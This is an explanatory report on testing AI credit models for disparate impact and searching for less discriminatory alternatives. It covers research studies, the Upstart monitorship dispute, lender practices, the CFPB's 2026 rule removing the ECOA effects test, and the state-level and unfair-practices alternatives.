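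The finished model doesn't need an applicant's race, but the fitting procedure uses past borrowers' race to set the model's weights. This makes a claim of disparate treatment stronger than it would be against a search among candidate models. If developers train on estimates of race, the procedure may also shrink the measured gap by exploiting errors in those estimates instead of narrowing the real gap.

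### What the searches found

Blattner and Spiess compared searches by several companies and by their own team, using a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. Some searches dropped inputs, one reweighted the training data, and others used automated methods, including penalized training. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* reports that the automated methods produced better combinations of accuracy and AIR than dropping inputs or reweighting. No automated method was always best, and further gains in fairness could reduce accuracy somewhat.

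This is good evidence for automated searches, since the results held across different populations and types of model. But the comparison may have put the older method at a disadvantage, because the credit bureau required the researchers to mask the names of some inputs. This limited how much the companies could use their knowledge of lending to decide which inputs to remove.

A lender that finds no alternative may simply have searched badly. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, tried to remove that doubt with a method that can search an entire class of models. It covers linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a scorecard does, and solves this problem:

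minimize gap(f)

subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε

Here f₀ is the lender's current model and f is the alternative. FNR is the share of good applicants whom a model denies, and FPR is the share of bad applicants whom it approves. The alternative can be worse on either measure by at most ε, which is usually zero. The solver returns the smallest gap it has found and a lower limit on the gap for any linear model. If the two are equal, no linear model can do better on those data.

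The researchers ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of current model, and three scenarios, including one in which fewer borrowers repaid. The method found an alternative in every audit and proved in 14 of them that the alternative was the best linear model. In 15 audits, the gains persisted on separate test data. The table shows four results for current models fitted by logistic regression. The gap is the difference in false negative rate (FNR) between two groups, in percentage points.

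| Data | Groups | Current gap | Alternative's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data | Thin and full credit files | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| FICO, with fewer borrowers repaying | Thin and full credit files | 13.9 | 9.5 |
| German credit data | Men and women | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Income data | Men and women | 0.9 | 0.0 |

None of the audits compared racial groups, and the largest improvements may be overstated. On the German data, the current model denied 36.2 percent of good applicants, while the alternative denied none and approved fewer bad applicants. But the search used about 200 people and 56 inputs, so it could fit those people far more closely than new applicants.

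The 18 successes also depended partly on ε. When the current model was a random forest, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun let the alternative be worse by up to half a percentage point. Without that allowance, they would have concluded that no linear alternative existed on the German data. Even a proof that no linear alternative exists doesn't rule out one that uses boosted trees or inputs the lender hasn't collected.

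### The Upstart dispute

Upstart's search used a real lender's model and showed why finding an alternative may not settle the question. In December 2020, the company agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center to let Relman Colfax monitor its model. In a 2020 letter, the CFPB also required Upstart to research approaches that might produce less discriminatory models.

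Relman Colfax found that Upstart's existing model had an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants. It trained many alternative models and published results comparing two of them with the existing one.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
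| Expected profit for Upstart's partners | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The firm withheld the exact AIRs and the formula for the error measure, which combines the risks of default and early repayment. The last row assumes that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly. Upstart would have earned more fees from either alternative because more people would have accepted loans. The banks and investors that funded the loans would have borne the losses.

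Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax then asked Upstart to apply the same standard to future models, and the two disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative model could lose.

In a hypothetical example of the disagreement, a lender measures the errors of its current model and an alternative model on the same five sets of borrowers.

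| Set of borrowers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 980 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 990 | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 984 | 1,006 | 1,015 | 993 | 1,027 | 1,005 |

The current model's results vary by set, and the standard error of its average is about 7 points. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because its average of 1,005 is within 7 points of the current model's 1,000. Upstart would compare the two models on each set and reject the alternative, because it is worse on all five, by an average of 5 points. In the real dispute, the standard error was 10 points, which was enough to accept Model 2 but not Model 4.

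Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether the alternative is less accurate, because some sets of borrowers are harder to predict than others and comparing the models within each set removes that variation. But a lender can be certain that a model is slightly worse and still have little reason to care. Relman Colfax was right to separate whether a model is less accurate from whether the difference matters, though its range does not measure the cost of an error either. The range depends partly on how many results are averaged. The firm calculated that with the 15 or more comparisons Upstart normally used, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would barely have qualified.

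The firm also checked whether small differences in accuracy lasted. It trained a baseline and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five groups of those later loans. This supports the firm's position only weakly, because the test used a simplified version of Upstart's model and the firm chose the alternative's inputs using data from the later period.

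In its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm warned that lenders who insist on no loss of accuracy would rarely adopt an alternative, because developers have usually already tuned the existing model for accuracy. Upstart replied that its business depends on accurate predictions, because investors will take their money elsewhere if loans perform badly. Upstart also said its own standard could still reduce disparities substantially, but the firm did not verify this.

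Upstart did adopt most of the firm's other recommendations, including searching for a less discriminatory model whenever an AIR falls below 0.90. Citing operating costs, it planned to use adversarial debiasing to narrow approval gaps only when an AIR falls below 0.80.

Other lenders judge alternatives by more practical standards. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues report that some accept an alternative within one or two percentage points of the current model, while others accept one that still beats the lender's previous model. Relman Colfax describes lenders that tolerate a 5 percent drop in a common accuracy measure before rebuilding a model, and allow an alternative the same drop. This last standard has an advantage over both sides' proposals at Upstart, because a lender can't easily call a loss unacceptable in a fairer model if it routinely accepts the same loss in its existing one.

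### The winner looks better than it is

Even when a lender knows every applicant's race, the model with the highest measured AIR among many candidates will tend to have a true AIR lower than the measured one. Suppose every candidate has a true AIR of 0.80, and chance differences in the test data give each measurement a standard error of 0.03. The table shows the average value of the highest measured AIR, assuming the errors are independent.

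| Candidates tested | Winner's measured AIR | Winner's true AIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

After testing 1,000 candidate models, the lender appears to have halved the gap, even though the true gap has not changed. The exaggeration is usually smaller in practice, because candidates tested on the same applicants share many of the same errors. The lender can check the result by testing the chosen model on applicants who were not used in the search. If it uses that second group to choose among several finalists, it needs a third group to test the final choice.

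A lender also needs to know when to stop, since it can always train another model. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for a lender that repeats one randomized training procedure:

1. Train a model, and discard it if it is not accurate enough.
2. Measure its gap in approval rates, and record the smallest gap found so far, U.
3. After t models, where t is at least 2, calculate

   p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

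4. Stop if U × p is less than γ. Otherwise, train another model.

Here p is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far, and δ is the chance that this limit ever fails. The next model can reduce the gap by at most U, so the lender can expect an improvement of at most U × p. The threshold γ is the cost of training one more model divided by the value the lender puts on reducing the gap by one unit.

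Suppose the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points and δ is 5 percent.

| Models trained | Limit on the chance of improvement | Limit on the expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.1 points |

If the lender decides that an expected improvement of less than one point is not worth pursuing, it can stop after 70 models. The guarantee still holds if the lender checks the results after every model. The lender can show the calculation to a court or its own compliance team.

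In the experiments, the rule typically continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and for more than that on the mortgage data. The true expected gain per model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10. Training was cheap at this scale, costing about $165 for some 4 million models.

The guarantee covers only more runs of the same procedure. It doesn't apply to a search like Relman Colfax's, where an optimization program chooses new candidates based on earlier results, and it can't rule out a better model built from different data. It limits how much the lender could gain by continuing the search, but it doesn't correct the selected model's measured gap, so the lender still needs fresh applicants for a final test.

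### What counts as an alternative?

If a plaintiff could judge models on past borrowers alone, a less discriminatory alternative would almost always exist. A model could store each past borrower's outcome and approve everyone who had repaid. It would make no mistakes on those borrowers but would be useless for anyone new. The German credit result is a milder version of the same problem. A definition of a less discriminatory alternative therefore has to refer to how a model will perform on future applicants, which nobody can know exactly.

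Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examine the definition of a less discriminatory algorithm in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes an argument in this literature that the definition must account for competing goals, including a business's constraints and risk tolerance. Lenders also need reasonable limits on the time and resources they put into the search, because there are too many possible models to search completely.

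The legal wording allows these judgments. Agencies and courts have variously asked whether an alternative is "equally effective," "approximately equally effective," or able to serve the same need. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) declined to require equal effectiveness under the Fair Housing Act. Its 2020 rule, which a court blocked, would have excluded alternatives with "materially greater costs." In 2023 HUD said that some added cost would not by itself rule out an alternative. Relman Colfax knew of no court decision on facts like Upstart's.

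### Should lenders have to search?

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that lenders should have to make a reasonable effort to find less discriminatory models, instead of leaving the task to plaintiffs. Lenders control the data and the training, while outsiders usually have neither. Without this duty, a lender has little incentive to look, because a search may produce evidence that the lender could have used a fairer model.

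NCRC's *CFPB Puts Lenders & FinTechs On Notice* reports that in 2023 a CFPB official told lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives and to test their models throughout their use, not just before launch. A 2024 post on Oxford Law Blogs predicted that the neglected third step of the disparate impact test was about to become important. The CFPB reversed this position in its 2026 rule, which left the question mainly to the Fair Housing Act.

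Lenders object that the duty has no clear limit. Hays and colleagues quote one industry blog's complaint that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed." The stopping rule partly addresses this complaint, and computing costs are a weak excuse for a lender that already trains many models to improve accuracy. But a lender also has to validate and document a new model. Upstart usually required an improvement of at least one point in its error measure to justify the cost of an update.

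A more fundamental objection is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself disparate treatment. In the example at the start of this section, replacing the late-payment rule with the card-use rule would approve 80 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white ones. Opponents can compare this to New Haven's decision to throw out its firefighters' exam.

Defenders of these searches can reply that New Haven threw out its exam results after candidates had taken the exam. The Supreme Court ruled against the city but said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that compares models before using any of them is closer to designing a test than to throwing out its results. An applicant also has no obvious right to be judged by a particular one of two equally accurate formulas.

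This reply is strongest when the lender searches among equally accurate models that never use race. It is weaker if the lender gives up accuracy to narrow the gap or uses race in training. The reweighting method in Blattner and Spiess's study is particularly hard to defend, because it gave less weight to borrowers from the disadvantaged group who had defaulted. The same default would therefore count less in fitting the model if the borrower was Black.

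FinRegLab lists whether debiasing methods that use demographic data are legal as one of the questions regulators should answer. Until regulators answer it, lenders have reason to prefer the methods that keep race furthest from training, even though some of the automated methods that did best in FinRegLab's tests used race directly. Black and colleagues likewise found that the effect of fair lending programs often depended on how well the programs handled what staff saw as legal tensions.

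## Who has to run these tests, and what do lenders do in practice?

No federal rule has required lenders to calculate an adverse impact ratio (AIR), search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) or run any other particular test. Large lenders tested their models anyway, mainly because examiners asked about the results. Since April 2025, federal agencies have withdrawn most of that pressure. The remaining reasons to test are the Fair Housing Act, state law and the risk of a private lawsuit.

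### How testing came to be expected

In January 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which then wrote the rules under ECOA, introduced the effects test in a footnote to Regulation B. The Board wrote that Congress had meant the approach of *Griggs* to apply to judgments of creditworthiness. It relied on committee reports, including a Senate report that left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" as well as its motives. This account comes from the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the test. Regulators added in official commentary that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could also be challenged under the test.

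None of this required lenders to run tests, but it made them liable for unjustified disparities, and a lender that never measured its disparities could not know whether it had any to justify. According to the consumer advocacy group NCLC, the Justice Department, HUD, the Federal Reserve and several other agencies jointly confirmed in 1994 that disparate impact claims could be brought under ECOA. Examiners could ask a lender at any time, without waiting for a complaint, how it knew that its policies were lawful.

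Regulators did not set specific expectations for models until much later. In January 2025 the CFPB published findings from its examinations of credit card lenders, some of whose scoring models had more than 1,000 inputs. The models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. Using open-source software, examiners found alternative models that predicted about as well with smaller gaps between groups. The agency directed the lenders to test their models and look for alternatives themselves, but it did not set a threshold or decide how much accuracy a lender should give up.

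### What practitioners described

The most detailed account of lenders' practices comes from Black and colleagues, who interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organizations. Everyone who worked for a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated fair lending team, and nearly all believed they had to test their models. Lenders usually began by rating each model's risk. They gave the fullest analysis to models that approved or priced loans and a lighter review to those that had less effect on customers.

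In the interviews, lenders' practices differed widely at almost every step. Every covered lender had a procedure, but it did not always include a statistical test. One lawyer's employer often skipped the test when a model used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could defend such a model and unsure what it would change.

| Decision | At some lenders | At others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test a conventional underwriting model | Full disparate impact analysis | No statistical test |
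| How to judge a gap | AIR, standardized mean difference or marginal effect | Comparison with each group's past default rate |
| How to look for an alternative | Train thousands of candidates | Remove one input at a time |
| How much performance an alternative may lose | 1 to 2 percent | None |
| What developers learn about the gap | A limited number of automated estimates | Only that they must change the model |

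The comparison with past default rates is a form of calibration check. Suppose 12 percent of a lender's Black borrowers and 6 percent of its white borrowers have defaulted, and a new model predicts the same rates. The lender would give the model a low risk rating and treat the disparity as justified. That may be a reasonable answer at the second step of an impact claim, which asks for a business justification, but it doesn't address the third step, which asks whether a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same business need.

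Most participants said they mainly looked for an alternative by removing one input at a time, a method called drop-one analysis. A former regulator said companies generally went no further. Several engineers thought the method no longer worked for complex models. Many lenders still avoided newer methods because they feared using race anywhere in a model's development would count as disparate treatment.

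The same fear led lenders to separate the people who built models from the people who tested them. Only the testing team had race data, and at some lenders the developers could not see the results either. One engineer said developers would learn that a model had failed and have to change it without knowing what was wrong. The two teams then passed versions back and forth until one was acceptable. The arrangement frustrated some participants so much that they left their jobs.

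A few lenders had begun to relax the separation. One gave its developers a tool that estimated a model's disparity without revealing any applicant's race. The lender limited how often they could use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer demographic information. The limit also makes developers less likely to pick a model whose disparity only looks small.

Even when the testing team found a better model, it could not require the lender to use it. Executives could reject the team's advice and accept the legal risk, and they also decided how much accuracy an alternative could lose. One vendor said that developers would treat a change of 0.000001 in the area under the curve (AUC) as meaningful. In practice, no test data could support such a fine distinction, so developers who apply this standard are in effect refusing to consider alternatives.

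### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Participants said they worried more about examiners than about plaintiffs. A lawyer at one lender said "we go through fair lending exams all the time," and that the lender searched for alternatives and documented the searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Fair lending teams also cited other companies' settlements to argue for more work at their own. A vendor who knew the insurance industry, where regulators had not required such tests, had not seen insurers test regularly.

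Examiners' interests also limited what lenders tested. Lenders mostly tested for disparities by race and sex, although ECOA also covers religion, national origin, age and other characteristics. One engineer said lenders saw little reason to develop more tests while regulators seemed satisfied.

For an examination, a lender typically prepared a memo on any model with a disparate impact. The memo listed the model's inputs, its accuracy, the test results, any alternatives the lender had found and the reasons for adopting or rejecting them. One engineer thought many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search more than a better model. When examinations lack a clear standard, a lender can satisfy an examiner with a well-documented search that was never likely to succeed.

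Voluntary testing can also create legal risk. ECOA keeps the results of some self-tests out of court, but Regulation B limits this protection to tests that produce new information, such as visits by paired testers. An analysis of the lender's existing application records does not qualify, so a plaintiff might obtain the results and use them against the lender. A lender that expects no examination may therefore prefer not to test.

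The interviews are good evidence of how these programs worked and what motivated them, but weaker evidence of how common each practice was, because Black and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have made their employers look better than they were, though many were openly critical. Most important, the researchers finished the interviews before the CFPB changed Regulation B, so the accounts describe lenders that still expected federal examiners to ask about disparate impact.

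### The federal reversal

The CFPB began to withdraw from disparate-impact enforcement before it changed any rule. In an April 2025 memo quoted by Black and colleagues, it ruled out bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence." Later that month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and give its enforcement low priority.

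| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The CFPB memo ends bias assessments that rest on statistics alone |
| April 23, 2025 | The president issues Executive Order 14281 on disparate impact |
| July 2025 | The OCC removes disparate impact from its fair lending booklet |
| November 13, 2025 | The CFPB proposes to remove the effects test from Regulation B |
| January 14, 2026 | HUD proposes to repeal its disparate impact regulation |
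| April 22, 2026 | The CFPB publishes its final rule |
| July 21, 2026 | The CFPB's rule takes effect |

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal without changes. Under the new commentary, a lender's neutral criteria violate ECOA only if they serve as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or hurting people because of a protected characteristic.

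Whether a lender breaks the law by subtracting points for certain ZIP codes now depends on why it does so. It still breaks the law if it chose the ZIP codes because most of their residents are Black, but the CFPB sees no violation if a fitting procedure found the same pattern in repayment data and nobody at the lender intended a racial effect. The new commentary does not settle what happens if the lender later tests the model, discovers the pattern and keeps using the model.

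Lenders' representatives asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their compliance. The agency declined because it considered the necessary guidance too detailed for a regulation, and it said it had no authority to explain how to comply with other laws. The rule therefore neither requires a lender to test nor assures it that testing is safe. In its discussion of the Constitution, the agency said that the threat of liability compels lenders to do fair lending analysis, which may make a cautious lender more nervous about continuing.

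### Does ECOA cover disparate impact?

The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. The statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. When the Supreme Court allowed impact claims under the employment and housing statutes, it cited phrases about an action's effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable." ECOA has no such phrase, and the agency does not think a committee report can substitute for one.

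Opponents reply that the Fair Housing Act's mortgage lending section has no such phrase either, and the Supreme Court still read it to allow impact claims in 2015. This is a serious difficulty for the CFPB, because that section is the closest match to ECOA in both subject and wording. The agency answers that other parts of the Fair Housing Act use effects language. The lending section also contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal, and ECOA has no similar exemption.

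Other arguments concern what Congress meant. ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider whether the violation was intentional. Opponents take this to mean that some violations are unintentional, but the CFPB thinks the provision may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. Opponents add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The CFPB gives little weight to what a later Congress declined to do.

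Lower courts have mostly sided with the opponents, though without much analysis. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted impact claims under ECOA, and two have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. The Supreme Court later vacated, on other grounds, one of the decisions accepting these claims, but it has never ruled on the question. Both readings are defensible, so the agency is wrong to present its own as obvious.

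The CFPB also argued that fear of liability discourages lenders from trying new methods and pushes them to balance their results by race, which might violate the Constitution. It thought the burden on developers could slow the use of AI models that expand access to credit. In *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, the trade group America's Credit Unions likewise expected the change to reduce uncertainty and help innovative lending programs.

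Opponents objected that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders balancing by race, and that lenders, unlike universities, do not have a fixed number of places to fill. The second point only partly answers the agency's concern, because replacing one model with another can still turn an approval into a denial for some applicants. The interviews are better evidence, because they describe lenders who were not balancing their results by race. Many kept race data so separate from model development that their developers could not learn how a model had failed, and some refused to give up any accuracy to narrow a gap. Choosing among finished models by their racial gaps, however, comes closer to what the CFPB fears.

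The two sides also disagree about whether a ban on intentional discrimination is enough for AI. The CFPB points out that such a ban still forbids a lender to use a neutral policy as a pretext for discrimination. Opponents argue that intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision, because the procedure that fits the model has no motive and the developers may never have looked at race. A disparate impact claim avoids this problem because it concerns the results.

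### The lawsuits against the CFPB

On May 27, 2026, four organizations asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to strike down the rule. The lead plaintiff, the National Fair Housing Alliance, lists the others as the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The companies sell statistical analysis, software and other fair lending compliance services (Mayer Brown, 2026), so they have a commercial interest in lenders continuing to test.

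The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread ECOA, failed to justify its change of position and did not follow the required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also argue that the rule is invalid because the agency's acting director was not properly appointed. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and it took effect on schedule.

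The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on October 29, in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the suit challenges the same three changes: the end of the effects test, a narrower ban on discouraging applicants, and new limits on lending programs for disadvantaged groups. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs, so NCLC has a stake in the dispute when it criticizes the rule.

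A victory in either case could restore the effects test, but lenders would still have no official measure or threshold. Individual borrowers can also bring impact claims under ECOA without waiting for these cases, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. But a lender that followed the CFPB's rule in good faith would have a defense under ECOA, even if a court later found the rule invalid. That defense does not cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

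### Housing loans and the states

HUD's regulation under the Fair Housing Act explains how a disparate impact claim works and who has to prove what, but it does not prescribe a statistical test. If HUD repeals the regulation, as it proposed in January, plaintiffs could still rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law now matters more.

On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's Department of Financial Services reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact "may constitute an unlawful discriminatory practice" under state law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The reminder did not name a test.

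In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a disparate impact rule that covers lending, employment and housing. The rule sets out how to prove and defend against a claim, but it doesn't give lenders a formula to calculate. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued over the rule in September 2026.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting model for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and keep written policies for overseeing them. It binds only Earnest, but it shows other lenders that a state may treat a failure to test as part of the violation.

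**Colorado.** Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader. As first passed, it required companies that used AI for important decisions, including lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess each system's effects every year. It did not require any particular measure of racial gaps. Banks could comply through their existing examinations if those were at least as strict as the law. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

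NCLC reports that Maryland amended its fair housing law in May 2026 to protect against policies with a discriminatory effect. Like the federal Fair Housing Act, the law concerns housing, so it would not help someone denied a credit card.

The federal government has also moved against state laws. In the April 2025 order, the president told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability. A second order, in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Neither order can cancel a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

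Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the CFPB's rule, and Greenberg Traurig advises lenders that operate in several states not to treat it as permission to stop monitoring. One commenter on the proposal predicted that it would hardly change banks' compliance programs, because banks would still face state enforcement and private suits. That prediction may be too confident. The practitioners whom Black and colleagues interviewed said that examinations drove their work much more than lawsuits did, and federal agencies have since stopped examining lenders for disparate impact. A nationwide lender still has legal reasons to test, but it may put less effort into searching for less discriminatory alternatives.

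### Could unfair-practices law take its place?

Some regulators and scholars have turned to consumer protection law, which forbids unfair practices whether or not they involve discrimination. Under the usual federal definition, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- The injury outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition.

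In 2022 the CFPB told its examiners that discrimination could be an unfair practice. A federal court in Texas struck down that change in 2023, ruling that the agency had exceeded its authority. States have their own consumer protection laws, and Massachusetts relied on both its consumer protection law and its fair lending law in its case against Earnest.

Gillis, Stacy and colleagues compared the two approaches and concluded that unfairness is a separate standard from disparate impact. In an invented example of the difference, a model denies 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and each pays $400 more for a loan elsewhere, or $400,000 in total. Another model would approve them, but it would also approve some people who default, which would raise other borrowers' costs by $150,000.

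The injury is substantial and greater than the benefit, and applicants who don't know how the model works have no obvious way to avoid it. The current model could therefore be unfair even if the 1,000 people had the same racial makeup as the other applicants. If the extra defaults would cost other borrowers $600,000 instead, the current model would probably be lawful under this standard, even if nearly all of the 1,000 were Black.

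Under this approach, an analyst can estimate the injury without knowing anyone's race, which avoids the errors of Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Unfair-practices law can also apply to companies that sell credit scores to lenders. ECOA generally does not cover these companies, because they do not extend credit themselves.

But the calculation needs information that lenders often lack, such as whether rejected applicants would have repaid and what they paid for credit elsewhere. It is also unclear when an injury is avoidable. A lender could argue that a rejected applicant could have avoided the injury by applying to a competitor, but that argument would be weak if most competitors bought the same score. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues think regulators would have to resolve such questions before lenders could use the standard to test a model.
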